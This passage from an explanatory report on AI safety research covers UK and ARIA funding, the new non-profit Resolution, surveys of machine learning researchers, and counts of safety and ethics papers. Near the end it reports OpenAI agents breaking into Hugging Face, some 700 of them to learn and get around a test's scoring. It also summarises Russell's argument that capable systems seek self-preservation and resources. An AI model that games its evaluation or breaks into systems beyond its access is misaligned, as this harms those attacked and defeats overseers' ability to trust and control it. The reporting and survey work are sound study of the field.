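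The applications suggest that academics in many fields will work on alignment if they are funded, though some applicants may have been interested mainly in the grant. It is too early to judge the research. The funding is less dependable than it first looked. AISI had promised another round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it promises other academic grants.

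### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), made a larger investment, giving £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees of safety. Researchers would write a formal model of the part of the world in which an AI acts and a specification of what counts as safe there. A computer would then check proofs that the AI met the specification. ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy to connect the specifications with what society values.

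ARIA planned to give the machine learning part of the programme to a single new organisation. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the June 2025 call for this part, with a budget of £18 million. Late that year ARIA shifted its effort from this part to the tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) explained that AI was changing society sooner than expected, so the programme had to have an effect sooner, and that feedback comes faster in information technology. The programme's founding director, known as davidad, has since handed over to Nora Ammann.

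ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a thesis, updated in May 2026, that focuses on these tools and on cybersecurity. The agency is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct, including code on millions of Android devices. This work is still relevant to safety because secure software would help contain a dangerous AI. But ARIA has moved towards the part of the problem that computer scientists already know how to state. Engineers can often specify what a piece of software should do, which is much easier than specifying good behaviour in the world at large.

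### The questions left over

Aaronson identified the same difficulty with debate. The theorems about provers and verifiers apply to statements already expressed mathematically, and he asks whether formalising "this AI will be nice" isn't "like, 90% of the problem". Debate theorists avoid this by letting a person judge the final subclaims, but the method then relies on that person's judgement.

Other academics are more confident that their fields have the right tools. Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, calls provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because attackers will target AI systems. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, another adviser, told UK AISI that such guarantees suit cases where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure.

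 Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, another adviser, told UK AISI that such guarantees suit cases where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure.

People in MIRI's tradition think the existing tools are not enough. Jeremy Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that nobody can safely build superintelligence without fundamental changes in how we understand minds. His colleagues on the team include Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* at MIRI. They are working on what concepts are, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen thinks curiosity must be part of researchers' motivation, because without it they easily drift away from the deepest confusions. A grant programme organised by discipline is likely to encourage that drift, since it rewards questions that the discipline already recognises.

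The team's new home is a non-profit rather than a university or public body. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team and Timaeus founded it in June 2026 as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. Irving left his post as AISI's chief scientist to lead the research, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus had already given up a tenured position in pure mathematics. Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to use AI systems to speed up its theoretical work.

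Its founders chose not to join an AI company because they might need to warn the public that alignment is failing, and because they think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few, mostly experimental, ideas. They consider universities too slow because they think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and groups that share ideas every six months would get very few chances to build on each other's work before then. Established fields had accepted these theorists, so their departure differs from MIRI's isolation, but it suggests that acceptance wasn't enough to keep them.

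Gillen worried that Resolution's focus on automation might lead it to advance capabilities, and Gillen's team doesn't want joining Resolution to be seen as endorsing everything else it does. Gillen also doubts that the team's work will be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers slowing the race towards it a higher priority.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. In 2016, under its old name, it gave MIRI a one-year grant of $500,000, which it limited because of its doubts about agent foundations.

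## What machine learning researchers think of safety and how much they publish on it

Most machine learning researchers, unlike reviewers, grant applicants and workshop audiences, have not chosen to deal with safety research, and the best evidence about them comes from surveys. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes.

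| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority | Expected a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

The latest results came out in September 2026 and were already more than 18 months old. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

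When nine in ten people don't answer a survey, those who do may be unusually interested in its subject. But the bias would have to be large to explain the 72% figure. If only half of all authors wanted more priority for safety, that half would have to be about two and a half times as likely to reply as the other half. In 2023 the organisers offered respondents $50, which probably attracted some people with no special interest in AI risk.

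The organisers could check for some kinds of bias. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author. But 59.0% of them saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, almost the same as the 57.8% among all respondents. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' peer-reviewed account of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. These checks compare people by seniority or background, so they can't show whether people who were already worried were more likely to reply.

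### Safety in general and alignment in particular

In 2023, 70% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey wanted AI safety research to have more priority. The survey defined such research broadly, as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce risks rather than improve capabilities. Its examples included research on existential risk, biased models and policy. A researcher thinking only of fairness in hiring software could therefore have answered "more".

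AI Impacts also asked a question closer to the dispute over where safety belongs. It showed respondents Stuart Russell's argument that a system may set variables its objective leaves out to extreme values, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources to do its task. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% dismissed it.

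But when AI Impacts asked how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, 31% said more valuable, 30% less and 39% about the same. The typical respondent in 2023 accepted the argument that had worried MIRI and Russell, but gave the problem no special priority. Some may have thought it too difficult, since 57% rated it harder than other problems in AI.

### How the wording changes the answer

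In December 2024, respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3% on average, up from 16.2% the year before. The median rose from 5% to 10%, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that much.

The 2023 survey shows how unreliable these numbers are. Some respondents gave an average probability of 16.2% that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. Others gave an average probability of 19.4% that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

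The figure was lower when a third question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of machines outperforming people at everything. On average, they gave 9% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome and 23% to an extremely good one.

These differences matter because critics have accused AI Impacts of steering its respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded both AI Impacts and campaigns on existential risk. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. The lower figure from the five-outcome question gives the critics some support, though that question did not mention disempowerment. Its median answer was still 5%, so at least half of the respondents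 did not dismiss the risk.

The results were very different when a survey asked researchers to name their own worries. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The survey sampled over 4,000 researchers, more than any AI Impacts survey.

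The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes. AI Impacts found the same order of concerns in December 2024. In its survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said this of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The 3% may be more useful to safety advocates who want to recruit machine learning researchers, since people are more likely to change their research because of their main worry than because of a probability they state when asked.

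None of the surveys is a good guide to when dangerous AI will arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that AI researchers may have no special skill at forecasting. Their respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics within 27 years. Less than three years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

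### Familiarity with the arguments

In 2025 Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about their opinions and their knowledge of safety concepts. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), the experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gather resources. The experts who knew least about safety concepts were the least worried.

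People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the correlation could arise even if the arguments persuaded nobody. Safety advocates therefore can't conclude from this correlation alone that more machine learning researchers would worry if they knew the arguments. The 21% also measures only knowledge of a term. Russell's argument in the AI Impacts survey contains the same idea without using the term, and most respondents thought the problem it described was important.

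In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Gates discussed with them the arguments that an advanced system might not do what its designers want and might resist being switched off. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Some of them were probably being polite, and there was no comparison group, but the result suggests that many researchers had never discussed the arguments at length, rather than having rejected them.

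### Which introductions researchers liked

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns tested whether machine learning researchers respond better to writing from inside or outside their field. They had 28 researchers who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from introductions to AI safety.

The readers preferred technical pieces written for a machine learning audience, mostly by machine learning researchers. Their favourite was *More Is Different for AI* by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. Essays by the language researcher Sam Bowman and by John Schulman also did well. Two longer, more philosophical pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, came last. Christiano's introduction to alignment did only slightly better than those two, although he had trained models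 at OpenAI for years.

This is the most direct evidence that insiders are more persuasive, but it is weak. The study had only 28 readers, and one of the best-rated items was a talk by Gates. The insiders' pieces were also more technical, so the readers may have responded to the style rather than to who wrote them. Christiano's low rating fits that explanation. The list included nothing from MIRI, so the study doesn't show how readers would have rated Yudkowsky's writing.

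Steinhardt's essay, the piece machine learning researchers liked best, also gives some reason to doubt Ngo's complaint that translating alignment ideas for them was a waste of time. The essay uses language familiar to these researchers to defend a method of the outside community, thought experiments about future systems. Steinhardt argues that researchers should take such thought experiments more seriously because larger models will behave in qualitatively new ways.

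### How many papers there are

Counting papers avoids the problem of who answers a survey, but someone has to decide which papers are about safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington grouped scientific papers into clusters based on the citations between them, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. Its Emerging Technology Observatory later counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research.

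Roytburg and Miller (2026) provide a check on that figure in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 terms from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics, and used a language model to discard papers that weren't about either field. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both.

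About 3.4% of the papers collected from twelve conferences dealt at least partly with safety. The share at general machine learning conferences is probably lower, because three of the twelve specialise in ethics, fairness or security. The yearly number of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, though the conferences were growing too. The field was still far from Hendrycks's goal of having over a third of machine learning researchers work on safety.

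A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. In early 2023, people in the safety community estimated that about 300 researchers worked full-time on technical AI safety, out of perhaps 100,000 in machine learning, or 0.3%. Most of the tenfold difference probably comes from research on subjects such as adversarial examples, often by people with no particular interest in advanced AI.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 literature review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, found a great deal of peer-reviewed work on practical problems with current systems, and argued that tying AI safety to existential risk could drive away people who do such work. Its argument relies on conference and journal papers, where researchers are least likely to express concern about existential risk openly. Hendrycks and his co-authors, for example, deliberately left that concern out of their 2021 agenda.

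The counts by Roytburg and Miller also omit preprints and forum posts, so they miss most of what MIRI and the early interpretability researchers wrote. Jan Kirchner and colleagues filled part of this gap in 2022 by collecting alignment research from forums as well as arXiv. They found that the research was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. A literature survey based on only one of these collections would describe a different field depending on which one it used.

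### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller focus mainly on the relationship between safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination and who should be held accountable for them. They describe two arguments that keep the groups apart. Ethics researchers object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers complain that demands for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

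One study found that 83.1% of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers were between authors in the same group. If people from two groups of about these sizes paired up at random, the figure would be close to 50%. Safety researchers were only slightly more insular, with 73.5% of their collaborations inside their own group, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The division is less complete than these figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller assigned an author to a group only if all the author's papers used that group's terms. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% used both groups' terms.

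Another of their results is little evidence of a special gap between safety and ethics. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most scientific networks rely on a few prolific people to hold them together.

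Co-authorship distance is a better sign of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, which is a real but modest gap.

These researchers all publish at the same kinds of conference, but sharing reviewers has not been enough to bring them together. It was not enough for the two groups that studied the insides of language models either. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with reviewers from both sides, and tests that check whether a model both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Those tests would suit machine learning well because they produce a score, though they would have the usual weaknesses of a benchmark.

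Data on co-authors can't easily show whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that it hasn't distracted researchers, who worry more about misinformation, manipulation and inequality than about AI with the wrong goals. As for funding, the donors who supported MIRI and the interpretability researchers cared specifically about catastrophe, but nobody has shown that they would otherwise have paid for research on discrimination.

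### Is the safety community too closed?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader criticism in 2024 after studying the safety community's culture, including its online forums, careers advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argued that the community's recruitment and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. Someone might discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation that shares the forum's donors, and win a grant to study a problem that the forum's members consider important. If so, agreement within the community is weak evidence that its ideas are right, because the community helped select the people who agree.

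Much of this description fits the history of agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability, and Hendrycks made a similar complaint about interpretability from inside the community. But Open Philanthropy paid a small panel of outsiders to critique MIRI's papers and cut the resulting grant, which a closed community would not normally do. Members of the community also disagree in public about whether agent foundations, RLHF and interpretability were good ideas.

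People in the AI safety community agree much more about the problem than about the solutions. Ahmed and colleagues' criticism is strongest on the problem, since people who doubt that advanced AI could be catastrophic have little reason to join the community's forums or apply for its grants. Surveys of people outside the community are therefore valuable even when their questions are imperfect. AI Impacts belongs to the community, but it partly answers the criticism by running such surveys.

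### Researchers inside the companies

Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts surveys probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds people to survey through conferences where these companies publish less than they used to. This matters because company researchers train the most capable models and may think differently from academics.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from academia and AI companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. If they are right, academics will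 be less and less able to examine the systems that company researchers worry about.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter about their own employers' work. Signing it probably took more courage than signing the 2015 Puerto Rico letter, which asked for more research and did not threaten anyone's product. But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agreed, or how many signatories already worked on safety.

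Individual researchers have gone further. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimisation and now at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The non-profit Palisade Research then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of the main companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half and Neel Nanda at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

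Palisade admits that these people are not a representative sample. It approached its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented. Hubinger, Irving and Nanda had all worked on alignment for years, so their statements show that people from the safety community have reached important positions in the companies, but not that the community has convinced the colleagues who build the models. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because an AI company pays her.

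Workshop attendance is another sign of interest. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, held its first Alignment Workshop a few months after ChatGPT's release. *AI in 2025* (Gleave, 2025) reports that the December 2025 workshop in San Diego, held just before NeurIPS, was the largest so far, with over 300 people. The organisers chose a time and place that made it easy for machine learning researchers to come. But 300 is few compared with the thousands who go to NeurIPS, and some of the workshop's attendees would have worked on alignment anyway.

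### What changed researchers' minds

Most of the growth in machine learning researchers' interest in safety in the AI Impacts surveys came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably isn't the main explanation. Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety rose by 20 percentage points. ChatGPT came out that November, and the share rose by only three more points over the next two years.

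By contrast, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and its successors seem to have made researchers expect advanced AI sooner without making many more of them want safety research to have a higher priority.

AI Impacts asks researchers how much priority safety research should get relative to its current level. Safety research had grown a great deal by 2024, so a respondent who said "more" in both 2022 and 2024 was probably asking for a larger total the second time. ChatGPT may therefore have changed researchers' views more than the almost flat trend suggests.

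The rise before 2022 happened while Open Philanthropy was making its first large grants, Russell's centre at Berkeley was training students, and the 2016 agenda was introducing safety problems to machine learning researchers. This field-building may well have contributed to the rise. But language models also improved greatly in those years, and biased algorithms became a public scandal, which matters because the survey counts research on bias as safety research. The surveys can't separate the effects of these causes.

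Much of the change may have come from newcomers with different views rather than from researchers changing their minds. Machine learning grew so quickly that most authors in 2022 had probably not been publishing in 2016. The 2023 survey weakly supports this explanation. Among respondents who had worked in their area for at least 20 years, 48.0% saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about ten percentage points lower than among all respondents. If newcomers account for much of the change, reaching students early would matter more than persuading established professors.

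The events of 2026 are even harder to credit to field-building, because a highly visible failure persuaded people when years of papers and workshops had not. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that people who expected catastrophe from AI seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies disclosed similar incidents, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both open to slowing down.

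Safety researchers affected what people learned from the attack. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits from the safety community, to investigate, and they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and get around the scoring. Without people who had spent years thinking about systems that game their objectives, the public might have heard only about a security breach.

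AI Impacts has published no survey results collected after the incidents. The nearest substitute is a survey of 103 authors of AI papers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, almost 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. With only 103 respondents, the newer figure has a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the difference does not prove that opinion has changed.

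Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This may be the same survey, with the count now including those who wanted a complete stop. If so, opinion has probably moved, though AI Impacts never offered stopping as an answer.

About 64% of Cybernews's respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the greatest dangers would come from how people use it.
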